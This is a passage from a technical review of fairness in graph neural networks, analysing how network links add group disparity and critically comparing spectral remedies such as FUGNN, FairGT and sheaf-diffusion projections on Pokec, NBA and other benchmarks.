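| Syn-1 | 0.7 points | 78.84, 1.76 | 86.96, 10.97 | 85.06, 1.77 | 80.22, 15.77 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 points | 71.04, 10.52 | 78.98, 22.04 | 74.74, 1.17 | 73.06, 31.87 |

In Syn-1, the links add 8 points of accuracy and 9 points of disparity (ΔSP). A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP below one point, so better prediction of the labels cannot explain the added disparity. FairGNN brings ΔSP back to the MLP's level and keeps 6.2 of the 8.1 points of accuracy gained, so most of the label information in the links can be separated from the disparity they add.

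The amplification ratio would not have predicted this. In Syn-1, about 68 percent of links join nodes with the same label and about 68 percent join nodes in the same group, so the ratio is close to 1. The distribution of links over the four combinations explains the result. The neighbour counts below are calculated from the link probabilities, and the accuracies for s = 0, y = 1 are calculated from the reported ΔEO.

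| Group and label | Neighbours with the same label | Neighbours with the other label | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, y = 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 81.9% | 95.4% |
| s = 0, y = 1 | 7.5 | 3.75 | about 81% | about 82% |
| s = 1, y = 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| s = 1, y = 1 | 10 | 5 | 76.3% | 92.3% |

Neighbours with the same label reinforce a node's label signal, and neighbours with the other label weaken it. Negative-label nodes in group 0 and positive-label nodes in group 1 have more same-label neighbours to average over, and they gain 14 and 16 points of accuracy, while the other combinations of group and label gain only one or two. These gains mean fewer false positives in group 0 and more true positives in group 1, and both changes raise group 1's selection rate relative to group 0's.

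Syn-2 reverses this pattern. Links are dense among positive nodes in group 0 and negative nodes in group 1, where the GCN's accuracy rises to about 88 and 82 percent, respectively. Its accuracy for positive nodes in group 1 falls slightly, from 65.6 to 64.4 percent. Links also join nodes of the same group more often than nodes with the same label (72 against 62 percent), so the ratio correctly indicates the direction of the effect. The GCN's ΔSP is nearly twice the base rate gap, which the labels again cannot explain.

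FairGNN is 4.2 points less accurate than the GCN on Syn-2 and 1.9 points less accurate on Syn-1. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since even a perfect classifier would lose 5.8 points of accuracy by meeting parity on Syn-2, but almost nothing on Syn-1. NIFTY raises disparity on both networks, so a method designed for fairness does not necessarily correct the disparity that the links add.

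### Disparity that comes from the labels

The GCN's ΔSP is far higher on the Sport network of basketball and baseball players than on either synthetic network. Qian and colleagues report that accuracy rises from 66.9 percent with an MLP to 95.2 percent with the GCN, while ΔSP rises from 30.4 to 81.1 points. A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 85.5 points, the gap between the groups' base rates, and the GCN comes close to that because it is nearly perfect itself. Its ΔEO is 3.5 points, against 9.0 for the MLP, so it finds the positive cases more evenly. Here the graph mostly passes on a difference in the labels, and no redesign of the links could remove the disparity and keep the accuracy. FairGNN lowers ΔSP only to 78.5 points.

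Occupation, the network of psychologists and computer scientists, is a mixed case. The GCN raises accuracy from 78.6 to 81.7 percent. It also raises ΔSP from 21.4 to 25.2 points, which better prediction would explain, since ΔSP remains below the base rate gap of 33.5 points. But better prediction would not explain why ΔEO rises from 13.1 to 16.0 points, which means the GCN's errors among people with a positive label are less equal between groups.

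On the reduced Pokec-z sample, the base rates differ by 3.2 points, but the plain GCN in Sasaki's benchmark had a ΔSP of 7.1, so the labels alone do not account for the disparity. Without an MLP trained in the same way for comparison, we cannot tell whether the rest comes from the features or the links.

### Balanced neighbourhoods

In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues tested whether neural networks pick up information about users' region. They trained an MLP and a GCN of the same size to predict working field on Pokec-z, without giving them region as a feature. They then froze the first layer of each and trained a simple classifier to predict region from its output. With the MLP's output, this classifier assigned everyone to the larger region, which is no better than guessing. With the GCN's output, it did much better for users whose friends lived mostly in the smaller region. The two networks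 differed only in that the GCN averages over friends, so the extra information about region must have come through the links.

Their proof that averaging amplifies bias is less convincing. It measures bias by how tightly each group's representations cluster around the group's centre, and shows that one round of averaging multiplies the mean squared distance from that centre by the average of 1/d, where d is a node's number of neighbours. But tight clusters reveal group membership only if the groups' centres stay apart, and the proof keeps the centre of all nodes fixed but not the centre of each group. It also assumes that links form without regard to group. In that case, averaging would pull the groups' centres together too and, by Jiang and colleagues' calculation, make group membership harder to detect.

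The remedy is better supported. If every node draws on the two groups in the same proportion, the groups' averages are equal after one round. BeMap therefore samples an equal number of neighbours from each group during training. If a user's friends all live in one region, it keeps a random quarter of them or four, whichever is more. It is also more likely to sample neighbours whose own neighbourhoods are balanced. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

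| Dataset | GCN | BeMap |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.62, 8.86 | 68.88, 0.74 |
| NBA | 72.16, 4.00 | 67.84, 3.91 |
| Bail | 85.89, 8.51 | 77.61, 2.87 |
| Credit | 75.80, 17.92 | 71.46, 10.51 |

On Pokec-z, balancing the neighbourhoods removes nearly all the disparity and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. We would expect this if averaging caused much of the disparity and region had little to do with the label.

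On Bail, balancing lowers accuracy by 8.3 points. The links there are closely related to the label but barely related to race, so there was little imbalance to correct, and balancing discarded much useful information. Part of the fall in ΔSP probably comes from less accurate predictions, since the base rates differ by 7.5 points between the racial groups. On NBA, balancing lowers accuracy by more than four points and leaves ΔSP almost unchanged, although ΔEO falls from 13.1 to 4.1 points.

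Lu and colleagues argue that only some links need this treatment. After several rounds, one node's influence on another depends on how many paths connect them, so links at well-connected nodes and in triangles should spread group information furthest. The argument is sound for a linear network, but on Pokec-n their filter worked equally well on random links.

It is also possible to keep every link and correct the result of averaging. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, bound the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities by

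(1/(2√2)) × (‖W‖δ + 2 × spread),

where W holds the final layer's weights, δ is the distance between the groups' mean representations, and the spread is the larger of the two groups' standard deviations after multiplication by W. Spread matters only because the function that turns scores into probabilities is curved. If the model predicts a number with a linear final layer, the spread term disappears.

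A smaller spread improves fairness in this bound but worsens it in Lin and colleagues' measure. The two are consistent because tight clusters expose group membership only when the group means differ. FairProp therefore follows each round of averaging with a projection that brings the group means together. If the means must be exactly equal, the smallest such change moves both to the overall mean and preserves the differences within each group. When base rates are nearly equal, as on Pokec, the difference removed by the projection contains little information about the labels. Kariotakis and Konar report that adding the projection to the model makes the parity gap much smaller, with negligible loss of utility.

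### Differences between neighbourhoods

Figures for a whole network can hide large differences between its members. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* found that in Pokec, the share of a user's friends with the same label and the share from the same region both vary widely. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) studies what happens to people whose neighbourhoods are unusual. A node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours with the same label.

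Their theorem concerns a linear GNN trained on data where group and label coincide, so the model cannot learn which of the two matters. It then scores two new nodes with the same label but from different groups. Let h be the homophily of the network, d the number of neighbours, and h + α the local homophily of both test nodes. The gap between their scores for the correct label is

c × (1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1)),

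where c depends on the training data and on how strongly the features encode group and label.

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the gap grows as α moves away from zero, but the formula only partly supports this. The gap is already c at α = 0 because group and label are confounded in the training data. With 16 neighbours and h = 0.75, the gap changes as follows.

| Local homophily of the test nodes | Gap in scores |
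|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.89c |
| 0.75 | c |
| 0.50 | 0.11c |
| 0.25 | −0.78c |

Higher local homophily widens the gap. As local homophily falls, the gap closes and then reverses, but the reversed gap is larger than the original only below about 0.19.

They also ran experiments on three networks, first with ordinary test nodes and then with test nodes whose local homophily was rare in the training data. The table gives the GCN's score minus the MLP's, in points, first for accuracy (micro-F1) and then for the parity gap. For tasks with more than two classes, they use the largest gap.

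| Network | Task and sensitive attribute | Ordinary test nodes | Unusual test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | ban from a crowdsourcing site, language | +6, −2 | −3, +7 |
| Pokec-Fair | one of five jobs, gender | +2, −34 | +2, −22 |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | one of five college majors, gender | +2, +6 | 0, +1 |

On Tolokers-Fair, the GCN is more accurate and slightly fairer than the MLP for ordinary nodes, but less accurate and less fair for unusual ones. Averaged over the seven GNNs tested, the parity gap was 8.6 points larger than the MLP's on Tolokers-Fair and 13.6 points larger on Pokec-Fair, but 3.4 points smaller on FB-Penn94-Fair. The increase was largest where the training and test neighbourhoods differed most, though three networks are too few to establish a trend.

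When Loveland and Koutra rewired the networks to be strongly homophilous, the gap for unusual nodes rose by 8.8 points on average. In heterophilous versions, where most links join nodes with different labels, the gap fell by 5.4 points. The theorem predicts the increase only for the most extreme neighbourhoods, so it can't fully explain it.

Pokec-Fair is the clearest evidence that a graph need not worsen disparity. The GCN's parity gap is 34 points smaller than the MLP's, with slightly higher accuracy, and even for unusual nodes it is 22 points smaller. The jobs include construction and healthcare, where the share of men and women is likely to differ greatly, so an MLP can reproduce that difference from individual profiles. If friendships cross gender much more often than they cross regions, averaging over friends would make the profiles of men and women harder to tell apart. Pokec-z and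 Pokec-n draw on the same social network, but the different sensitive attribute and task in Pokec-Fair appear to reverse the effect of the links.

### Testing a particular network

An average over datasets cannot show whether the graph adds disparity, because datasets where it amplifies disparity and datasets where it reduces disparity can cancel out. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, the average ΔSP over all datasets is 8.57 points for a GCN and 8.47 for an MLP, with standard deviations of about 10 points or more. Even on one dataset, the answer can depend on the measure. On NBA, Qian and colleagues' GCN has a smaller ΔSP than their MLP but a larger ΔEO (3.32 against 0.78 points).

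For a given dataset, the comparison should start with an MLP and a GNN with the same layers, features, training split and stopping rule. If the GNN's ΔSP is higher, the base rate gap and ΔEO help show whether the increase only reflects better accuracy. A ΔSP well above the base rate gap, or a rise in ΔEO, suggests that the added disparity comes from the features or the links.

Rewiring could then separate those two. Each step picks two links that join the same pair of labels and swaps their partners. For example, two positive users who each have a negative friend would exchange those friends. Every user keeps the same number of friends with each label, but after many swaps the friends' regions are close to random. If a GNN retrained on the rewired network has the same accuracy and a smaller ΔSP, the regional pattern of the links was adding disparity. The test requires every user's label,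 so it suits the reduced Pokec samples better than the full ones, and it can serve only as a diagnosis.

In Syn-1, some combinations of group and label have more same-label neighbours than others. The exchange would preserve this imbalance and so miss the cause of the disparity. Counting these neighbours for each of the four combinations would reveal the imbalance. Thinning the links until the counts match, then training again, would measure how much of the disparity it causes.

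## Should low frequencies be kept or suppressed?

If a network's links add disparity, a remedy has to target the graph patterns responsible for it. Some spectral methods keep the lowest frequencies and discard nearly everything else. Others, such as Kose and colleagues' filters, damp the low frequencies that align with the sensitive attribute. Researchers using either approach report smaller gaps between groups with little or no loss of accuracy.

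### Keeping the strongest eigenvectors

*FUGNN* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the matrix's eigenvalues, ordered by absolute size, and p₁, p₂, … the matching eigenvectors. For the normalised matrix Â, μ is 1 − λ, the factor by which averaging multiplies a pattern, so large positive values of μ correspond to low frequencies.

Let h be the feature column that holds the sensitive attribute, and αᵢ the amount of pᵢ in it. After l rounds of averaging, the cosine similarity between the result and the original h is

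Σ αᵢ²μᵢ^l / (√(Σ αᵢ²μᵢ^(2l)) × √(Σ αᵢ²)).

Three lemmas describe what happens as l grows:

- If μ₁ is larger in absolute value than every other eigenvalue, the similarity tends to the cosine between h and p₁.
- If j eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, it tends to √(α₁² + … + αⱼ²)/‖h‖, which is at least 1/√j times the sum of the cosines between h and those eigenvectors.
- The influence of every other eigenvector shrinks in proportion to (μᵢ/μ₁)^l.

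It is a standard result that repeated multiplication by a matrix turns almost any signal into the strongest eigenvector. Luo and colleagues newly connect this result to fairness by treating a high similarity as a sign that the model protects the sensitive attribute. They conclude that a GNN should keep only the strongest eigenvectors, which also describe the overall shape of the network.

FUGNN therefore computes the K eigenvectors with the largest |μ|, with K at most ten in practice. This took 10 seconds on the full Pokec-z sample, against 50 minutes for all the eigenvectors. A small transformer then encodes the K eigenvalues as sines and cosines, compares them with one another through self-attention, and produces a new factor eᵢ for each. If P holds the K eigenvectors, the filtered features are

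H′ = P diag(e₁, …, e_K) PᵀH.

This is a graph filter with learned responses at K patterns and zero response at all others. Each layer joins H′ to the unfiltered features H before applying its learned weights, so the classifier can still use each user's own profile.

FUGNN selects eigenvectors without using the sensitive attribute, so it keeps the same eigenvectors of Pokec whether the aim is parity between regions or between men and women. It keeps those with the largest |μ|, which are mostly low-frequency on large homophilous networks but not on every graph. In the six-user graph, the factors for plain averaging are 1, 1/3, 0 and −2/3, so K = 3 would keep the constant pattern and the two highest-frequency patterns, and would remove the region pattern.

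### Similarity to the sensitive attribute is not fairness

If a representation stays similar to the sensitive attribute s, a classifier can predict s from it, so high similarity may simply mean that the model has preserved s.

The four-block network with separate frequencies shows that high similarity to the original signal does not guarantee fair selection. Region is an eigenvector in this network, so averaging shrinks it without changing its shape, and its similarity to the original is exactly 1 after any number of rounds. By the premise of *FUGNN*, this is perfect protection, but one round of averaging on this network led a classifier to select everyone in one region and nobody in the other. The similarity is undefined for a method that removes region completely, because the remaining signal is all zeros.

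The limit in the first lemma also depends on how researchers code the groups. If everyone had the same number of friends, p₁ would be constant, and the cosine between h and p₁ would depend only on the groups' sizes and codes. On the reduced Pokec-z sample, the cosine would be 0.80 with the larger region coded 1 and the smaller coded 0, 0.61 with the codes reversed, and 0.27 with codes of 1 and −1. The choice of codes doesn't change who is friends with whom, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.61 cannot reflect any difference in fairness.

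High similarity gives no reason to expect equal selection rates, even on the more charitable reading that neighbours' regions have not blurred a user's own. Avoiding this blurring could matter if the aim were to keep the recorded attribute intact.

### FUGNN's results

FUGNN may work even if the argument for it is unsound. Luo and colleagues compared it with a GCN and seven other methods on six datasets, and separately tested a version of FUGNN that keeps every eigenvector. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

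| Dataset | GCN | FUGNN, all eigenvectors | FUGNN, at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74.73, 25.90 | 76.75, 3.79 | 80.18, 1.43 |
| Credit | 73.87, 12.86 | 74.39, 3.05 | 77.02, 0.62 |
| German | 71.20, 8.43 | 69.20, 5.07 | 72.80, 1.05 |
| Bail | 89.80, 7.47 | 96.39, 6.51 | 96.78, 5.99 |
| Pokec-z, full | 66.24, 7.32 | out of memory | 68.38, 0.53 |
| Pokec-n, full | 66.53, 6.57 | out of memory | 68.48, 0.80 |

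The gaps on Pokec are as small as the experiment could detect, because chance alone would produce gaps of 0.6 to 0.7 points on test sets this size.

But discarding eigenvectors explains only part of the improvement. ΔSP fell by 24 points on Income and 12 on Credit, and the version that keeps every eigenvector achieves 22 and 10 of those points, respectively. Most of the gain on these two datasets must come from other parts of the design, such as the learned factors or the path for unfiltered features. Removing the transformer step raised ΔSP by 0.5 to 2.2 points, depending on the dataset.

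Credit is again a poor test, because FUGNN is slightly less accurate on it than labelling everyone positive. Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining ΔSP on Bail partly to the model's high accuracy. They are probably right, since that ΔSP is smaller than the base rate gap in the dataset.

The results for different values of K on Pokec are more informative.

| Eigenvectors kept, K | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
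|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.54, 0.70 | 68.59, 0.24 |
| 3 | 68.12, 1.32 | 67.91, 1.05 |
| 5 | 68.55, 2.51 | 68.05, 1.18 |
| 7 | 68.36, 1.60 | 68.27, 3.18 |
| 10 | 67.73, 1.23 | 68.36, 3.68 |
| 100 | 66.79, 3.67 | 67.10, 4.17 |
| 5,000 | 65.56, 4.74 | 65.97, 5.73 |

FUGNN reaches near-parity on both networks with a single eigenvector (K = 1). On a connected graph, the strongest eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and mainly reflects how well connected each user is, so this version of FUGNN is close to an MLP that also receives a measure of each user's connections. It leaves out the low-frequency patterns where Kose and colleagues found that region shows up most strongly. On Pokec-n, adding the next nine eigenvectors raises ΔSP from 0.24 to 3.68 points and ΔEO from 0.12 to 5.40, while accuracy hardly changes. Adding more low frequencies should not widen these gaps if low frequencies protect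 fairness.

So FUGNN and the suppressing filters may reduce disparity on Pokec in the same way, by removing the patterns that distinguish the regions. Luo and colleagues did not include an MLP baseline, which would have shown how much of FUGNN's success comes from using so little of the graph. It is also unclear whether their gaps would hold on new data, because they chose K by comparing ΔSP and ΔEO on the test set, which favours values of K that happened to suit the test users.

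### The same rule in graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node, so it needs an extra encoding of where the links are. In *FairGT*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove the same lemma as in *FUGNN* and use the strongest adjacency eigenvectors as that encoding, instead of the usual eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues.

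FairGT also links every user to everyone in the same group and sums features over these artificial links. A second lemma shows that the sensitive column keeps its original pattern under this operation, because each member of a group receives the same group total. These encodings reveal only group membership, which a method for parity would normally withhold.

The reported gaps are nevertheless only 0.38 points on NBA, 0.26 on German and 0.58 on Bail. The gaps on NBA and German are far smaller than chance alone would produce with so few people in the test sets. On Bail, FairGT is 95.7 percent accurate, while even a classifier given every true label could reach only about 96.5 percent at the same ΔSP. FairGT is therefore within a point of the best possible result, although the published method has no penalty on disparity. Luo and colleagues chose the number of eigenvectors after comparing fairness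 and accuracy, and this kind of selection can push gaps below the level expected by chance.

One of their experiments replaced the adjacency eigenvectors with Laplacian ones, which raised ΔSP on all five datasets, for example from 2.66 to 4.28 points on Income. This mostly compares two ways of choosing low frequencies, so it doesn't test which frequencies to keep. When all nodes have the same degree, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and the largest positive adjacency eigenvalues correspond to the smallest Laplacian ones. The experiment's ΔSP figures for German and Credit are also both 6.12 points, which suggests a copying error.

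*FairGE* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to networks where some people have not disclosed the sensitive attribute, filling the missing values with zeros. According to its theorem, after many rounds of averaging, the padded attribute is as similar to the true one as the complete attribute would have been. This follows because averaging turns almost any starting signal into p₁. The theorem would also hold if users' ages replaced the padded attribute, so it does not show that filling in zeros recovers any information about group membership.

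FairGE's accuracy on Credit is between 77.1 and 78.2 percent, about what constant predictions would achieve. Its results on AMiner-S, a network of researchers with affiliation as the sensitive attribute, are better evidence. With a tenth of affiliations missing, FairGE reached 89.1 percent accuracy and a ΔSP of 3.6 points, compared with 88.9 percent and 5.2 points for a GCN. This modest gain comes from the whole system, not from the choice of eigenvectors alone.

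### Why slow patterns can preserve disparity

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* gives the opposite advice. It treats a GNN as a process of diffusion, in which values spread over the links like heat:

dx/dt = −Lx.

The component of x at frequency λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so low-frequency patterns fade slowly. If one of these patterns correlates with the sensitive attribute, the difference between groups outlasts most other information. In the four-block network with separate frequencies, region has λ = 0.375 and the label has λ = 0.75. At t = 2, the region component is at 47 percent of its original size and the label component is at 22 percent.

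The paper uses sheaf diffusion, which is more flexible than ordinary diffusion. Each user has a short vector instead of a single number, and each link has two matrices, one for each end. For each link, the process multiplies each user's vector by the matrix at that user's end, then reduces the difference between the two results. If each user has one number and every matrix equals 1, this is ordinary diffusion.

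Neural Sheaf Diffusion (NSD) learns the matrices from the features of the linked users, so a link between users with different labels need not make their representations alike. NSD includes the GCN as a special case, so results about sheaf diffusion also apply to simpler networks. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) had earlier applied sheaf diffusion to tabular data. It builds graphs whose links encode fairness constraints, so that diffusion moves the data towards satisfying them.

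The paper measures disparity as |⟨z, x⟩|, the absolute value of the dot product of x with the group vector z. It calls a process geometrically fair if this measure tends to zero over time, and its three changes to the Laplacian are meant to achieve this. In the table, vⱼ and λⱼ are the chosen low-frequency eigenvectors and their frequencies.

| Method | Modified Laplacian | Effect |
|---|---|---|
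| Vector projection | L + γzzᵀ | Shrinks the difference between group averages directly |
| Spectral projection | L + γ Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ | Raises each chosen frequency from λⱼ to λⱼ + γ |
| Spectral filter | A polynomial in L that approximates λ + γ Σ exp(−(λ − λⱼ)²/(2σ²)) | Raises all frequencies close to the chosen ones |

Vector projection needs only one extra dot product per layer. The other two need the low-frequency eigenvectors, and the paper suggests computing these once in advance. But the learned matrices change the Laplacian from layer to layer, and the proofs use the eigenvectors of each layer's own Laplacian.

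### What the proofs guarantee

For all three methods, the paper proves that |⟨z, x⟩| tends to zero. With vector projection, the added term makes x lose energy at a rate of at least γ⟨z, x⟩² while the group averages differ. For the two spectral methods, the proof also assumes that every eigenvector with a component along z has a frequency above some positive minimum.

Ordinary diffusion can meet this guarantee without modification. On a connected graph where every user has the same number of friends, diffusion removes every pattern except the constant one, so all users eventually have the same value. The groups then have equal averages, but no information about the label is left. Fairness in the long run therefore doesn't distinguish a good classifier from one that has erased everything. A more useful measure is how much information about the label remains when information about region has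 faded, particularly because the NSD models in the experiments had at most six layers.

The paper also shows that, under vector projection, the measure falls exponentially at rate γ until it reaches a level of order λ_max/γ, where λ_max is the highest frequency. The proof gives no rate below that level. The modified process stays within a distance of order γ from the original one, so a small γ limits both the loss of useful signal and the gain in fairness.

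A further proposition extends the long-run guarantee from continuous time to separate layers, treating each layer as a step of length one. As stated, it cannot hold for every γ. In the four-block network, each step under vector projection multiplies region by

1 − 0.375 − γ.

With γ = 0.625, the difference between regions disappears after one layer. With γ = 2, each layer multiplies the difference by −1.375, so it grows and changes sign every time. The guarantee requires γ below 1.625 in this example. A trained network also has learned weights and nonlinear functions, which may prevent this growth at larger values of γ, and the paper's search for vector projection included values up to 100,000.

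### Results on five datasets

The experiments cover the NBA network, the two reduced Pokec samples, and similarity graphs built from the German and COMPAS tabular datasets. The table shows NSD with diagonal matrices, which worked best overall, and reweighting, which adjusts the importance of training examples and uses no graph. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

| Method | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | German | COMPAS | Average |
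|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSD, unmodified | 60.40, 7.33 | 69.75, 9.30 | 67.68, 2.69 | 28.80, 0.00 | 65.78, 37.76 | 58.48, 11.42 |
| Vector projection | 66.34, 1.69 | 70.01, 0.38 | 69.24, 0.75 | 70.40, 1.82 | 58.59, 20.86 | 66.91, 5.10 |
| Spectral projection | 62.38, 2.72 | 71.36, 6.14 | 69.61, 2.42 | 71.20, 0.00 | 66.43, 25.90 | 68.20, 7.44 |
| Spectral filter | 75.25, 3.90 | 68.13, 6.95 | 68.93, 2.94 | 72.40, 1.44 | 66.17, 14.73 | 70.18, 5.99 |
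| Reweighting | 64.36, 4.97 | 70.27, 0.27 | 71.12, 0.25 | 76.80, 9.22 | 68.96, 11.30 | 70.30, 5.20 |

The best variant, the spectral filter, averaged 70.18 percent accuracy with a ΔSP of 5.99 points, compared with 70.30 percent and 5.20 points for reweighting. The reported spreads are about four points for accuracy and five for ΔSP, so neither method is clearly better. The paper's text ranks the spectral filter first on distance from perfect accuracy and parity, but its table shows a slightly smaller distance for reweighting, 30.52 against 30.68. Undersampling had the lowest average ΔSP of all the methods tested, at 3.73 points, with 66.75 percent accuracy.

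Suppressing low frequencies seems to improve NSD's accuracy by nearly 12 points on average across five datasets. Much of this comes from the German dataset, where the unmodified model gave everyone the less common label and was right for only 28.8 percent of them. Another large part comes from the NBA dataset, which has about 100 players in its test set. On the other three datasets, suppression changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.3 points.

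The average improvement in parity also comes mostly from one dataset. The spectral filter lowered ΔSP by an average of 5.4 points compared with the unmodified model, and COMPAS contributed 4.6 of those points. Reweighting was both fairer and more accurate on COMPAS. Average ΔEO worsened from 4.6 to 6.3 points, although the methods do not target it.

On Pokec, vector projection brought ΔSP below one point on both samples without lowering accuracy, while the spectral methods left it at six or seven points on Pokec-n. We would expect this if region and label share frequencies but are almost uncorrelated, since projection can then separate them and a frequency filter cannot. But the result depends on the type of matrix, as vector projection with orthogonal matrices had a ΔSP of 15.3 points on Pokec-n, more than either spectral method. Each figure comes from a single final run, and chance alone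 would produce gaps of about two points on these test sets.

In the paper's experiments on Pokec-z, accuracy tended to fall and parity to improve as γ rose, even though region and label are nearly unrelated in that network. Accuracy sometimes increased, possibly because the modified Laplacian lets information travel more easily through the network.

### Both rules on the four-block networks

The effects of the two rules are clear on small networks where every relevant frequency is known. Suppose K = 2 and every pattern within the blocks has a smaller averaging factor than the patterns kept. The keeping rule then keeps the constant pattern and one other. The table shows what happens to the region and label signals in the filtered features.

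| Frequencies | Keep two patterns | Damp eigenvectors aligned with z |
|---|---|---|
| Region 0.375, label 0.75 | Keeps region, loses label | Removes region, keeps label |
| Label 0.375, region 0.75 | Keeps label, loses region | Removes region, keeps label |
| Both spread over 0.5 and 0.625 | Keeps half the energy of each | Damps both |

Keeping low frequencies helps when the label varies more slowly over the graph than the sensitive attribute, and it can be done without knowing anyone's sensitive attribute. When the sensitive attribute is smoother than the label, keeping low frequencies preserves information that a fair classifier should ignore. Judging by its homophily figures, Pokec-n is this unfavourable case, because region, the sensitive attribute, is much smoother than the label. FUGNN can still do well there if K is small enough to leave region out, or if the unfiltered features contain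 enough information about the label.

Damping helps in the first two cases because it selects eigenvectors by their alignment with z, not just their frequency. A rule that damped every low frequency would fail in the second case because it would remove the label.

In the third case, neither way of choosing whole eigenvectors works. Region is v₁ + v₂ and the label is v₁ − v₂, so damping both patterns weakens region and label together. Vector projection does better, but not perfectly. One round of averaging turns the label into

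0.5v₁ − 0.375v₂ = 0.4375y + 0.0625s.

The label was unrelated to region before averaging, but averaging has added a region component one seventh as large as the label component. Vector projection subtracts the group difference present at the start of each step, which is zero here, so it does not remove what averaging adds during that step. It can limit the build-up in later steps but cannot prevent it. Projecting after each round, as Kariotakis and Konar do, would remove the new component immediately and leave 0.4375y.

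### An experiment that would decide between them

The published results cannot settle the disagreement, because FUGNN and the geometric methods differ in architecture, datasets and tuning as well as in the frequencies they keep. A direct test would use one GNN on the reduced Pokec samples, where all the eigenvectors are available, and change only the set of eigenvectors used for averaging:

- none, which makes the model an MLP;
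- the ten with the lowest frequencies;
- the same ten without the three most closely aligned with z;
- all except those three;
- all except three other low-frequency eigenvectors with little alignment.

If the premise of *FUGNN* is right, dropping the three aligned eigenvectors should make the sensitive attribute less similar to its original form and increase disparity. If slow, aligned patterns cause disparity instead, dropping those eigenvectors should reduce it, and dropping the three unaligned ones should make little difference. If the MLP does as well as the best of the other models, the gains come from using less of the graph, and the choice of frequencies matters little.

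Researchers should choose settings using validation data only. Because each test set would have fewer than 2,000 users, they should also use many random splits and average the signed difference between the regions' selection rates, so that chance differences cancel out. They could check the result by repeating the test on the same networks with gender as the sensitive attribute. The ten lowest-frequency eigenvectors would stay the same, but the three most closely aligned with z would probably change, so only the suppression account predicts that a different set of eigenvectors should be removed.

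## Does overlap predict how much accuracy is lost?

If parity reduces accuracy because s and y share frequencies, classifiers should lose more accuracy on networks where s and y overlap more. The published results allow only an indirect test. Kose and colleagues plotted both spectra for Pokec, but for most other networks only counts of people and links are available. These counts are enough to calculate the correlation between s and y, which is a lower limit on their overlap, and the homophily of each signal, which shows roughly where in the spectrum its energy lies.

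### From Pokec to Sport

One way to compare networks is by how much accuracy a method loses for each point of ΔSP it removes. The table compares each method with the plain GCN from the same study.

| Network | Correlation of s and y | Method and study | Accuracy lost (points) | ΔSP removed (points) | Accuracy lost per point of ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, reduced | 0.03 | Threshold filter, Kose and colleagues | 0.23 | 5.55 | 0.04 |
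| Pokec-z, reduced | 0.03 | FairGNN, Sasaki | 0.46 | 4.11 | 0.11 |
| Pokec-z, full | 0.07 | FairGNN, Qian and colleagues | 3.39 | 2.35 | 1.44 |
| Occupation | 0.36 | FairGNN, Qian and colleagues | 0.78 | 2.49 | 0.31 |
| Occupation | 0.36 | NIFTY, Qian and colleagues | 3.61 | 4.35 | 0.83 |
| Sport | 0.85 | FairGNN, Qian and colleagues | 0.63 | 2.64 | 0.24 |
| Sport | 0.85 | NIFTY, Qian and colleagues | 6.21 | 10.92 | 0.57 |

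Region and label are almost unrelated in Pokec, so a method can in theory achieve parity there with almost no loss of accuracy. The filter's result is consistent with this. But FairGNN lost more accuracy per point of parity gained on the full Pokec-z sample than either method did on Sport, so a particular method may still lose more accuracy than the low correlation requires.

On Sport, where race and sport nearly coincide, all three models came within four points of the highest accuracy that the base rates allow at their ΔSP. A classifier with the GCN's ΔSP of 81.1 points can be at most 97.8 percent accurate, and the GCN reached 95.2 percent. The limit falls to 96.5 percent at FairGNN's ΔSP of 78.5 points and to 92.4 percent at NIFTY's 70.2. FairGNN reached 94.5 percent and NIFTY 89.0 percent.

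Qian and colleagues' rule for choosing the final epoch also kept their results far from parity, because it accepts only epochs with at least 90 percent of the best validation accuracy. If the best epoch is 95 percent accurate, the rule excludes every epoch below 85.5 percent, and a Sport classifier with at least that accuracy must have a ΔSP of at least 56 points. The experiment therefore could not have shown how much accuracy is lost when disparity is greatly reduced.

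On Occupation, the accuracy ceiling is about 95 percent, and no model comes near it. The links had added 3.1 points of accuracy and 3.8 points of disparity, of which FairGNN kept 2.3 and 1.3 points respectively. NIFTY was slightly less accurate than the MLP, with about the same ΔSP and a larger ΔEO (17.5 points against the MLP's 13.1), so it gained nothing from the links.

### Labelling errors in the largest benchmark

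Sasaki's benchmark covers nine graphs, but some of its column and row labels appear to be wrong. For the reduced Pokec-z sample, Sasaki lists a homophily of 0.58 for region and 0.96 for the label. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses the same sample and reports 0.958 for region and 0.585 for the label. Kose and colleagues also found that 96 percent of the sample's links join users from the same region, so the headings of Sasaki's two homophily columns seem to be swapped.

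The benchmark's entries for Bail and Credit also seem to be swapped. Correlations calculated from the counts of people are 0.08 for Bail and 0.04 for Credit, but the benchmark lists the reverse. With both corrections, 81 percent of Bail's links join people with the same label and 52 percent join people of the same race, close to the 78 and 52 percent in Qian and colleagues' data.

The correction changes the results for the knowledge graphs. In YAGO, 97 percent of links join people in the same nationality group and 87 percent join people with the same label. In Wikidata, only 44 percent of links join people of the same gender, while 80 percent join people with the same label. The gender figure is plausible for a network of family ties, since parents and children often differ in gender.

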